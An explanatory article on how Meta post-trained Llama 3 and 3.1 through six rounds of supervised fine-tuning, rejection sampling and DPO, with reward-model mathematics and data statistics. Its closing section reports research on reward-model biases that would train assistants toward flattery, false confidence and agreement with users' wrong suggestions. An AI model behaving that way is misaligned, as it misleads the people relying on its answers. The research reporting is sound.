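# How Llama 3 was post-trained: six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO

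## Background: the training methods Llama 3 combined

Llama 3 is a family of large language models that Meta released in 2024. A large language model is a neural network that writes text, and its developers train it in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over an enormous collection of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Meta's Llama Team published its procedure for both stages in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024).

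Meta post-trained Llama 3 with a few basic methods that it or other groups had already used, arranged in a fixed sequence that it ran six times. Meta's report on the process still mattered to outsiders. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names it as one of two reports that gave real hints of how much more complex post-training at large companies had become than anything in academic papers.

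### What a pre-trained model lacks

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. A model learns a great deal from that much text, such as grammar, facts and programming languages, and uses it to continue whatever text it receives. Lambert explains that a pre-trained model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and then Italy, because questions often appear in lists.

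Lambert also gives a real example of how the 405-billion-parameter model, before any post-training, completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling, plant breeders' rights, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered the same prompt in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

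The usual explanation for why pretrained models follow instructions poorly is that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this point in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Their results suggest that making a model larger is not enough to fix the problem. Human labelers preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training.

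Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's ability post-training creates and how much it merely brings out. The 2023 *LIMA* paper proposed that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pre-training, so a fairly small set of examples is enough to teach it the right format. Lambert thinks the paper draws the wrong lesson from a sound intuition. In his view, a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but the gains do not always carry over to harder skills. Llama 3 fits Lambert's view better, since Meta added tool use during post-training and saw strong improvements in coding and reasoning at the same stage.

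### The methods, applied to one prompt

A pre-trained model may continue a user's question instead of answering it. If someone types "My basil plant is wilting. What should I do?", the model could continue the text as a gardening forum post: "I've had it for three weeks and it gets plenty of light. Thanks in advance!" That is a reasonable prediction of web text, but it doesn't help the user.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most direct remedy. The developer pairs the prompt with a target answer, such as "Push a finger into the soil. If it feels dry, water the plant well; if it feels soggy, let it dry out and check that the pot drains." Training then adjusts the parameters so that each token of this answer becomes more likely after this prompt. This is next-token prediction, as in pre-training, except that only errors on the answer count. After enough examples, the model also answers questions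 for which nobody wrote a target. The method is the same whether people or models write the targets. Hired labelers wrote them for InstructGPT. For the July 2024 models, the vast majority of SFT examples were synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them, according to Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024).

Each SFT example contains only one answer, however, so it doesn't show what a worse answer would look like. Good answers also take effort to write, whereas people find it much easier to pick the better of two. Preference pairs address both problems. Each pair has two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, an annotator might choose the finger-in-the-soil answer over one that recommends watering twice a day whatever the soil is like. The label is relative, so a chosen answer can still be wrong if the rejected one is worse.

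Developers can't pay people to judge every answer a model produces, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate those judgments. It learns from preference pairs to give any answer a score. For *Llama 2*, the predecessor of Llama 3, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) started from a copy of the chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Training pushes the score of the chosen answer in each pair above that of the rejected one. With enough pairs, the reward model can score answers no annotator has seen, such as a suggestion to move a basil plant out of the midday sun. Its scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgment. If the annotators happened to favor long answers, for example, a padded answer may score well without being helpful.

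Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use these scores. The developer has the model write, say, ten answers to the basil question, scores them all, and keeps only the highest-scoring one as a target answer for SFT. The model then trains on the best of its own output, with no person writing anything. But if all ten answers recommend watering twice a day, the best one will too. The model also gets no direct signal about what to avoid, because the other nine answers aren't used in training.

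Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method, which means that it improves a model's behavior by trial and reward. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, meaning the rule by which it produces an answer to a prompt. Under PPO, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes similar answers more likely if the score was good and less likely if it was poor. The updated policy then writes the next answer. Data sampled from the model being trained is called on-policy data.

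Touvron and colleagues described rejection sampling as broader and PPO as deeper. Rejection sampling samples many answers to each prompt from the starting model, while PPO samples one answer per prompt from a model that includes all earlier updates. They added that this difference shrinks when a developer repeats rejection sampling with successively newer models, as Meta did.

PPO also has to limit how far the policy changes, because the policy can drift towards quirks of the reward model that yield high scores. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of training, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from it. PPO is laborious to run because several large models have to work together, and one of them has to generate text throughout.

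Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during the training step (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023). For the basil pair, DPO compares how likely each answer is under the policy with how likely it is under the reference model. The update then raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with a stronger push when the policy currently has the two in the wrong order. Under certain assumptions about how people choose, DPO has the same goal as PPO with a reward model, which is to achieve high reward without straying far from the reference model.

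One drawback of DPO is that the pairs are fixed before training begins. If the two basil answers came from a much older model, DPO may train the current policy to avoid a mistake it no longer makes. Using pairs from a close predecessor ("recent-policy" data) reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Rafailov and colleagues also tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and Meta later applied it to one nearly seventy times larger.

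### From Llama 2-Chat to Llama 3.1

In 2022, InstructGPT established a standard sequence of SFT on human demonstrations, reward model training and PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. They noted that developers could repeat the last two steps indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy each time.

Meta took up that suggestion with Llama 2-Chat in July 2023. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting SFT examples at 27,540, partly because the model's own answers were often as good as those annotators wrote. They turned to comparisons instead, gathering more than 1.4 million. They trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5 (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Until V4 they used only rejection sampling. After that they also applied PPO to the checkpoint (a saved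 copy of the model's weights) that rejection sampling had produced. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models trained on those answers.

The DPO paper came out in May 2023, but Lambert recalls that no clearly influential model used the method until that autumn, when developers found that it needed a surprisingly low learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each update). By the time the first Llama 3 models appeared, DPO had worked well in open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

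Those first models came out on April 18, 2024, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Meta's announcement (2024) listed four post-training methods: SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), a post in Lambert's newsletter, noted the same day that DPO was the only one not already used for Llama 2. Meta did not say in what order it used the four methods or whether it used all of them on both models. The post's guess at the order was SFT, rejection sampling, DPO and then PPO, though it acknowledged that each model might have had only one of the last two.

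Meta credited PPO and DPO together with large gains in reasoning and coding. It explained that a model facing a hard question will sometimes produce the right chain of reasoning without being able to select it, and that training on preference rankings teaches the model to select it. This is plausible, but the announcement gives no separate figures for the two methods, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

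On July 23, 2024, Meta released a 405B model together with new versions of the 8B and 70B. Each round of post-training now consisted of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO, and no longer included PPO. The Llama Team had tried PPO and found that DPO took less compute on large models and gave better results.

| Release | Date | Sizes | Post-training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO |
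| First Llama 3 models | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO, DPO |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO |

Meta moved away from PPO in two steps. In April it released models trained with PPO and the newly added DPO, and in July it published a recipe that kept DPO and dropped PPO. The common shorthand that Llama 3 replaced PPO with DPO leaves out the April models, which used both.

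*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports results only for the July models, which it calls "Llama 3" for brevity. That is also the official name of the April models, so the two are easy to confuse. Here, "Llama 3.1" means the July models and "the April release" means the earlier pair. The distinction matters because we can't infer from the July recipe how Meta trained the April release. Meta also intended the April release for use in English and trained it on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 handles eight languages and up to 128,000 tokens at once.

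Llama 3.1 comes in 8B, 70B and 405B versions, and the procedure that the Llama Team described applies to the 405B unless otherwise noted. Meta did not set out a separate step-by-step procedure for the two smaller models, but it used the 405B to improve their post-training, much as the largest Llama 2-Chat had supplied answers for the smaller Llama 2-Chat models.

Meta post-trained the 405B model in six rounds. In each round, annotators compared pairs of answers, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. Meta then used the reward model to pick the best of many sampled answers to each prompt. It fine-tuned the pre-trained model on these and other examples, then applied DPO with the most recent preference pairs. The improved models wrote the answers that annotators compared in the next round.

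## How one round works and what carries over to the next

At the end of each round, Meta had a better assistant and more human comparisons. It used both in the next round, the assistant mainly to generate data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a process that can be summarized in seven steps.

1. Annotators chat with several models from the previous round. For each prompt they see answers from two different models and mark the better one. This gives Meta new prompts and new preference pairs.
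2. Meta trains a reward model on all the preference pairs it has so far, leaving out those in which the two answers were close in quality. Training starts from the pre-trained checkpoint and produces a model that can score any answer.
3. Meta runs rejection sampling on the annotators' prompts. The best checkpoint from the previous round typically writes 10 to 30 new answers to each prompt, and the new reward model picks one. This gives Meta a set of prompts with one model-written answer each.
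4. Meta assembles the SFT data. It combines the answers from step 3 with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-curated data, filters the result, and adjusts the proportions to suit a wide range of benchmarks.
5. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on this mix, which produces an SFT checkpoint.
6. Meta trains the SFT checkpoint with DPO, mainly on the most recent preference pairs. This produces the round's finished assistants.
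7. Meta gives several of these models to the annotators and uses the best checkpoint to sample answers in the next round.

Human comparisons therefore affect the assistant in two ways. In step 6, the assistant trains on them directly. In step 3, they influence it through the reward model, whose scores determine which answers become SFT targets. The DPO update doesn't use those scores. Meta skipped rejection sampling for tool use after seeing no gains on its tool benchmarks. At each of steps 2, 5 and 6, Meta also trained several versions of the model and averaged their weights.

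### One prompt across two rounds

Suppose an annotator in round 3 asks how to keep a basil plant, a fern and a cactus alive during a ten-day vacation. Two models from round 2 answer. One gives each plant its own watering plan, while the other recommends soaking all three before leaving, which could rot the cactus. The annotator marks the first answer as better.

The pair goes into the reward model's training set. The prompt also goes into rejection sampling, without the two answers the annotator saw. The best round-2 checkpoint generates, say, 20 new answers to it, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes an SFT target. That answer may well be better than the one the annotator chose, since it is the best of 20 rather than of two, but this depends on the reward model having learned that soaking is bad for cacti. Finally, DPO uses the original pair to make the separate watering plans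 more likely relative to the soaking advice.

In round 4, the pair is still in the reward model's training set, along with newer pairs. It has probably left the DPO set, although the Llama Team wrote that it "primarily" used recent batches, so some older pairs may remain. The prompt could also get a better target answer, because a stronger model can now write the candidates and a newer reward model can score them. The Llama Team did not specify whether it reused old prompts this way.

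Meanwhile, annotators chat with the models from round 3. As the models improved, Meta made the prompts more complex to target areas where the models still lagged. For example, an annotator might now add that a neighbor can visit only once, that the apartment gets no direct sun, and that the plan has to fit on a sticky note.

### What Meta kept and what it replaced

| Ingredient | What Meta used in a new round | What happened to earlier material |
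|---|---|---|
| Pairs for the reward model | All pairs so far, minus close calls | Kept |
| Pairs for DPO | Mainly the latest batches | Mostly dropped |
| Model that writes answers for rejection sampling | Usually the previous round's best checkpoint, or the best one for a capability | Replaced |
| Models that annotators compare | Several models from the previous round | Replaced |
| SFT examples | A newly adjusted mix | Not disclosed |
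| Starting weights for SFT | The pre-trained checkpoint, on the likeliest reading | Not reused, on the same reading |

A preference comparison from an earlier round is still evidence of what people prefer. For example, advice to soak a cactus is bad whichever model gives it, so a comparison that rejects it remains useful for training a reward model, which has to score answers of every quality. It is less useful for DPO, because the current model may no longer make that mistake. The Llama Team noted that recent batches of comparisons are closer to what the model being trained would write.

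Lambert makes the same point about preference data in general. Models differ in how they write, so comparisons between answers from a closely related model are more reliable for training. He says developers use "on-policy" more loosely here, to mean data from the current family of models. He says the need for such data is not well documented, but cites research that found it particularly important.

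Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, said in a July 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space that annotators worked with the largest Llama 3.1 model and that Meta passed the benefit of their annotations on to the two smaller ones. If the 8B and 70B models trained on the same preference pairs, even their newest pairs contained answers from a much larger model.

A round could also use several models to generate answers for rejection sampling, each in the subject where it was strongest. For coding prompts, Meta used a code expert, a branch of Llama 3 with extra pre-training on code.

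### Where the first answers came from

The loop can't start without a working assistant, because annotators can't usefully compare answers from a model that only continues text. For Llama 2, Meta paid people to write example answers. Scialom told Latent Space that his team considered doing this again for Llama 3 but decided that people would write worse answers than Llama 2 could. The team instead used the final version of Llama 2 to answer the prompts and trained the new model on those answers.

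Scialom explained the decision with an example about doctors. Most of their diagnoses are good, but some are wrong, so a model that learns to imitate doctors will also learn to be wrong some of the time. A doctor who compares two diagnoses can usually tell which is better, even if they might have made the same mistake themselves. On this view, human effort is more useful for judging answers than for writing them. Scialom acknowledged that the argument is weaker for the hardest tasks, where both answers may be bad, and said annotators could then correct the better answer by hand.

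According to Scialom, almost none of the answers in Llama 3's post-training were written by humans. The summary that accompanies the interview omits "almost" when quoting him, which makes the claim too strong. It also quotes him as saying that post-training relied purely on synthetic data from Llama 2. That can only be true of the start, because later rounds trained on answers from Llama 3 models.

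The Llama Team's figures fit the version with "almost". The clearest example is the multilingual SFT data, of which human annotations from linguists and native speakers made up 2.4%. Multilingual examples were only about 3% of the whole SFT mix, so if both percentages describe the same data, these annotations were less than 0.1% of the total. The full amount of human writing was larger, because another 44% of the multilingual data came from existing datasets, such as exam questions and translated news, much of which people had written for other purposes.

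The safety data also included human writing. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalog page that reproduces Meta's description of the model, mentions human-generated data from vendors alongside synthetic data but doesn't give the proportions.

Models wrote nearly all of the answers, while people wrote most of the prompts that annotators used and compared the answers. This is consistent with Meta's statement, which Interconnects noted at the time, that the fine-tuning data for the April release included more than 10 million human-annotated examples. An example counts as human-annotated even if a person only chose between two model-written answers.

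Llama 2's contribution to the 405B model in particular is less clear. The post-training chapter of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not mention Llama 2 as a source of answers. Scialom was describing the start of Llama 3 post-training as a whole, and by April 2024 Meta had already released 8B and 70B assistants that were much better than Llama 2. These could have supplied the first answers for the 405B, in which case Llama 2 would have contributed only indirectly, through them.

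### Why Meta worked in rounds

One reason for working in rounds is that a better model can write better training data. Meta gave this reason in its July announcement, crediting the repeated procedure with producing the highest-quality synthetic data for each round. But in early coding experiments, training the 405B on its own answers didn't help and sometimes made it worse, until Meta began checking the code by running it. A model learns something new from its own answers only if there is a way to tell the good ones from the bad, so each round also needs new human comparisons or some other test.

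Working in rounds also let Meta find and correct mistakes. In the early rounds, it found too many emojis and exclamation points in its data and wrote rules to filter or change those examples. In later rounds, it added system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) during rejection sampling to give the answers a suitable tone and format. In a single large training run, Meta would have found these problems only after spending most of its budget.

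In Interconnects (2024), Lambert argues that developers probably train in several rounds mostly for practical reasons. Annotation companies deliver comparisons in batches, so a lab can start training on the early ones while people are still producing the rest. Smaller runs also reduce risk because they show whether the project is on track.

Lambert's textbook gives the example of a six-week contract worth about $500,000, with data delivered each week. The lab and the annotation company use the first weeks to settle the instructions, and the lab expects to throw out more of the early data. By week four or five, the new data should be visibly improving the model. According to Lambert, labs can't always postpone deliveries, because annotation companies schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. A lab whose model isn't ready may have to keep paying for comparisons between answers from a model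 it doesn't trust.

Meta probably spent far more than that. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that preference data for the final model cost $10 million to $20 million or more. He based this rough estimate on figures for Llama 2 and on rumors, but it gives an idea of how expensive a bad batch could be.

Another benefit, according to a member of the Llama 3 post-training team quoted in the same post, was that people working on code, mathematics and other areas could explore separately, "funneling data into the same, simple loop". Each group could improve its own data without designing its own training method, and the next round would show how well everything worked together.

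The practical reasons explain the timing of the rounds better than the need for them. Even if an annotation company had delivered every comparison on the first day, none would have included answers from the round-5 model, because that model did not exist yet. A lab that wants preference data on its latest model's answers has to alternate between training and annotation.

### What Meta has not disclosed

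Each round seems to have started again from the pre-trained model, though the Llama Team never states this outright. The team describes fine-tuning "pre-trained checkpoints" with SFT and then applying DPO. It also used the same learning rate and similar numbers of SFT steps in different rounds, which makes sense if each round repeated the whole process. In a passage about code, the team describes each round as building on the previous one, but explains that the improved model generates better data for the next round, which can happen without reusing the weights.

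Before Llama 3, Meta trained five versions of Llama 2-Chat, starting each from the base model. It trained the first three on answers from only the previous version. The third became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhymes, so Meta trained later versions on the best answers from all earlier ones.

If Llama 3.1 also started over each time, what a model learned in one round could reach the next model only through the training data. A side effect of DPO in round 2 would disappear in round 3 unless it had affected the sampled answers. A skill could also fade if the new data no longer covered it, as happened with Llama 2-Chat's ability to rhyme. It would therefore be useful to know whether Meta kept SFT answers from earlier rounds. The Llama Team reports that the final mix repeated some high-quality sources several times and reduced others, but not how old those sources were.

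It is also unclear which pre-trained checkpoint the early rounds used. Scialom dated the start of the large training run to January 2024. On April 18, Meta wrote that its models with over 400 billion parameters were still training and published results from an early checkpoint. It released the finished 405B on July 23. If all six rounds took place after pre-training, they had to fit between its end and July 23, a period of about three months at most.

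Some of the work clearly began before pre-training was complete. Until then, Meta used a multilingual expert to collect annotations in other languages. It also used its strongest Llama 3 model with an 8,000-token context window to summarize long documents for the training data, so it had a capable assistant with the shorter window when it prepared that data. In separate work on image understanding, the Llama Team discarded old preference data when, for example, the underlying pre-trained model had changed. This evidence doesn't show that the early rounds of the 405B used unfinished checkpoints, but it makes the idea plausible. If they did, Meta had a simple reason to start over, because an assistant built on an old checkpoint would lack everything the base model had learned since.

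*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* also doesn't report how many preference pairs there were, either in total or in each round. It breaks them down by subject, with general English at about 82%, but we can't tell whether the "latest batches" used for DPO contained a tenth of all the pairs or half of them. The Llama Team also doesn't explain how it chose the best checkpoint, even though that choice determined which model wrote the next round's answers.

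Meta published benchmark results for the finished Llama 3.1 models but not for the assistants from each round, so the gain from any one round is unknown. The closest evidence comes from the image work, where human evaluators preferred the DPO model to its SFT starting point in every iteration. The Llama Team didn't report the margins, and the result compares two stages within a round rather than one round with the next.

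Meta also did not explain why it stopped at six rounds. According to Interconnects, Llama 2 had five rounds and Nvidia's Nemotron had four, and nobody knew whether there was a limit on the number of rounds. Scialom told Latent Space that the benefits of more annotation had not yet leveled off. A seventh round might therefore have helped, although he was talking about the amount of data, not the number of rounds.

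## Human comparisons and the reward model

At every turn of a conversation, annotators marked the better of two answers and rated it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other. Meta later split each conversation by turn, so a conversation with four turns gave four comparisons, each with the earlier turns in its prompt.

The two models behind each pair could differ in training data, post-training recipe and the subjects they were good at. For Llama 2, Meta had paired two variants of the chat model and also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. For Llama 3, the Llama Team wanted to cover different strengths and make the data more diverse. Diversity matters because the reward model can only learn from what differs between the two answers. If both plans for the vacation plants overwater the cactus, choosing between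 them doesn't teach the reward model that overwatering a cactus is bad.

How developers generate answers affects how those answers differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used an automatic method to describe the differences between paired answers in seven public datasets. In one, PRISM, researchers sampled answers independently from 21 language models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In another, Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers under an instruction to express diverse values, and these differed more in content. Pairing different models could therefore produce more evidence about tone than about substance, though this may not fully apply to Meta's models, which were much more closely related than the 21 in PRISM.

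### Why annotators judged answers and sometimes edited them

Scialom also gave Latent Space an example from poetry to explain why people judge better than they write. He said he would be terrible at writing a haiku about language models, but he can tell which of two poems he prefers. Annotators can thus provide useful data on answers they couldn't have written, and Scialom thinks this could take a model beyond human ability.

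The argument for comparisons is strongest when an annotator can judge quality quickly, as with a poem. To judge a long program, an annotator may have to do much of the work of writing one. If both programs crash, the annotator can only pick the less broken one, and training on that choice moves the model towards a program that still doesn't work.

Annotators could therefore edit the answer they chose, either by rewriting it directly or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own work. This produced three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Scialom called this method "teacher critic" and described it as a way out of a local minimum, where the model can't reach a good answer through small improvements to what it already writes. An edit adds an answer that neither model produced, so it combines a written demonstration with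 a comparison. The Llama Team reported that "a portion" of the data had three answers but didn't say how large that portion was.

### What the comparisons covered

| Subject | Share of comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens in prompt | Tokens in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 1,000 | 36 | 271 |
| Coding | 6.9% | 3.2 | 1,621 | 114 | 463 |
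| Multilingual | 5.2% | 1.8 | 1,299 | 77 | 421 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 708 | 47 | 130 |
| All of Llama 3.1 | 100% | 3.8 | 1,042 | 45 | 284 |
| All of Llama 2, for comparison | 100% | 3.9 | 799 | 31 | 234 |

General English includes factual questions and instructions that the model must follow precisely. The other three categories make up only 18% of the comparisons, but they were new. According to Scialom, his team had collected no annotations for code, reasoning or other languages for Llama 2. The reasoning and tools category has by far the shortest answers, perhaps partly because annotators compared individual messages when a model used tools.

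The average prompt and answer together have about 330 tokens, while the average example has more than 1,000. The rest is presumably earlier conversation. Prompts and answers were both longer than for Llama 2, which the Llama Team took as a sign that the training tasks were more complex.

Lambert estimates in Interconnects that this data cost 10 to 20 million dollars or more, which may leave out much of the experimentation and evaluation. If Meta had bought 1.4 million comparisons, the number it collected for Llama 2, each would have cost roughly 7 to 14 dollars. But the number for Llama 3.1 is unknown, so this only gives a sense of scale.

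### Why Meta discarded close calls

For both reward modeling and DPO, Meta used only pairs in which the annotator had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better", dropping the two weaker grades. For Llama 2, it had apparently trained on all four grades.

The Llama 2 results show why comparisons between similar answers are of little use. Touvron and colleagues measured how often their helpfulness reward model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred. From the strongest grade of preference to the weakest, the rates were 80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7%, where chance would give 50%. Annotators also agreed with one another less often when the answers were similar, so a label on a near-tie may reflect little more than one person's taste that day.

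As the models improved, the filter probably discarded a growing share of the comparisons Meta had paid for. In the Llama 2 project, the share of near-ties rose sharply over 14 batches of annotation, because annotators increasingly had to choose between two good answers. Harder prompts and pairs of models with different strengths would both have helped to limit near-ties.

The filter may also have made the reward model less useful for rejection sampling, where it chooses among 10 to 30 answers that usually come from the same checkpoint. Many of those answers will be about equally good, and a reward model trained only on clear differences has little training in detecting small ones. The Llama Team didn't publish a test of this, or any accuracy figures for its reward model.

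### From choices to scores

The reward model has to produce a score for each answer, but the annotators only supplied choices. The standard way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength *p* and assumes that item *i* beats item *j* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

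An answer with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so Lambert follows the usual practice of writing each strength as an exponential, *p* = *e*^*r*, where the score *r* can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

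Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the formula doesn't put scores for different prompts, such as a plant question and a coding question, on the same scale.

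Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimizing the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a prompt *x* with chosen answer *y*_c and rejected answer *y*_r, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the separate watering plans a score of 1.5 and the soaking advice −0.5. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 12% and the loss 2.13. The training signal would be about seven times stronger, so the model learns mostly from pairs it ranks wrongly or scores almost equally.

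The formula assumes that each answer has one stable strength and that disagreement is noise. Real annotators don't fit these assumptions very well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that the typical annotator gave inconsistent judgments on similar prompts. Meta reviewed its annotations and gave annotators feedback, which may have reduced the problem. But even consistent annotators can disagree with one another. If half of them prefer brief answers and half prefer thorough ones, the model learns to score the two equally, even though each annotator prefers one to the other.

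For Llama 2, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. The Llama Team describes a single reward model for Llama 3.1 that covers different capabilities.

### The margin that Meta removed

The basic loss makes no use of how strongly the annotator preferred an answer. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues therefore subtracted a margin *m* from the gap, with a larger value for stronger preferences:

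$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

They tried two sets of margins. The small set ran from 1 for "significantly better" to 0 for the weakest grade, and the large set ran from 3 to 0.

Suppose the annotator rated the separate watering plans "significantly better" than the soaking advice. Without a margin, the gap of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, and training does little to widen it. A margin of 3 is subtracted from the gap, leaving −1. The loss rises to 1.31, and the push to widen the gap becomes about six times stronger. The gap would have to reach 5 before the loss fell back to 0.13. A pair with the weakest grade has a margin of 0, so its loss is unchanged.

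| Annotator's grade | Large margin | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with small margins | Accuracy with large margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margin helped by only about half a percentage point on average. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, which Touvron and colleagues warned could be a problem for methods such as PPO that are sensitive to the reward distribution.

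For Llama 3.1, the Llama Team removed the margin because it saw diminishing improvements as the data grew. This makes sense, since a large dataset contains many comparisons between good and terrible answers, and the model can learn from these that their scores should be far apart. Two other changes also made the margin less useful. After Meta discarded the weaker grades, a margin could only have separated "better" from "significantly better". And rejection sampling keeps the answer with the highest score, no matter how far ahead it is.

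In one experiment, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 pairs with a version of DPO. The model classified 64.0% of test pairs correctly when margins were scaled to the known strength of each preference, compared with 61.5% when the margin was fixed. The gain was larger than Llama 2's, with a tiny fraction of the data. The setups are too different to compare directly, but the results are consistent with Meta's explanation that margins matter less when data are plentiful.

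### Several answers in one row

A reward model normally processes each answer separately, together with its prompt. A batch of 512 pairs for Llama 2 therefore took up 1,024 rows, and the model processed every prompt twice. For Llama 3.1, Meta put each prompt and its two or three answers into a single row, with the answers in random order.

Sharing a row saves many tokens because much of each example is earlier conversation. At the average lengths in the table above, two separate rows contain about 2,080 tokens, while one shared row contains about 1,330, or 36% fewer. If there is also an edited answer, the shared row is about half as long as three separate rows combined.

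The Llama Team called this an approximation of the standard method. A language model processes text from left to right, so its computation at each token can depend on everything earlier in the row. If the soaking advice comes second, its score can depend on the watering plans before it as well as the prompt. The reward model might score it lower because a better answer came first. The first answer's score isn't affected in this way because no other answer comes before it.

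If the chosen answer always came first, the reward model could learn to score the first answer higher regardless of content. Shuffling the answers prevents this, but a less serious problem remains, because a later answer's score can still depend on an earlier answer.

Developers can make a shared row equivalent to separate rows by blocking attention between the answers and restarting the position count for each one. The word "approximation" suggests that Meta didn't do both, though it gave no details. In Meta's experiments, it reported, the shared row made training more efficient without reducing accuracy. Meta didn't say whether the reward model later scored the candidates for rejection sampling separately or in a shared row.

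### What a reward model can get wrong

A reward model learns whatever predicts the annotators' choices, including features that have little to do with quality. Movva and colleagues measured some of these in data from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. Among answers of equal length, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points, and users often favored toxic answers over refusals. Annotators for HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, instead preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. The annotators and their instructions therefore strongly affect what a reward model learns.

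A reward model can also exaggerate a slight tendency in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier in jargon, while trying to keep everything else the same. They then compared the choices of four reward models, two of them based on Llama 3 models, with people's choices. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet on the pairs rewritten to test jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. The result for vagueness was similar. For lists, which people also liked, the choices differed in only about 15% of cases.

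Length is the best-known bias, and developers have tried hard to remove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are overrepresented among chosen answers in preference datasets, so a reward model can easily learn to treat length as quality. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. An older model rewarded padding, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns more generally that correcting one bias can shift the optimization towards others, because a reward model relies on several related cues at once.

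Other faults concern honesty. Fein and colleagues found that the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to sound confident. When the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The two built on Llama 3.1 8B did so 31% and 58% of the time. Removing a single direction from the model's internal representation reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but this couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

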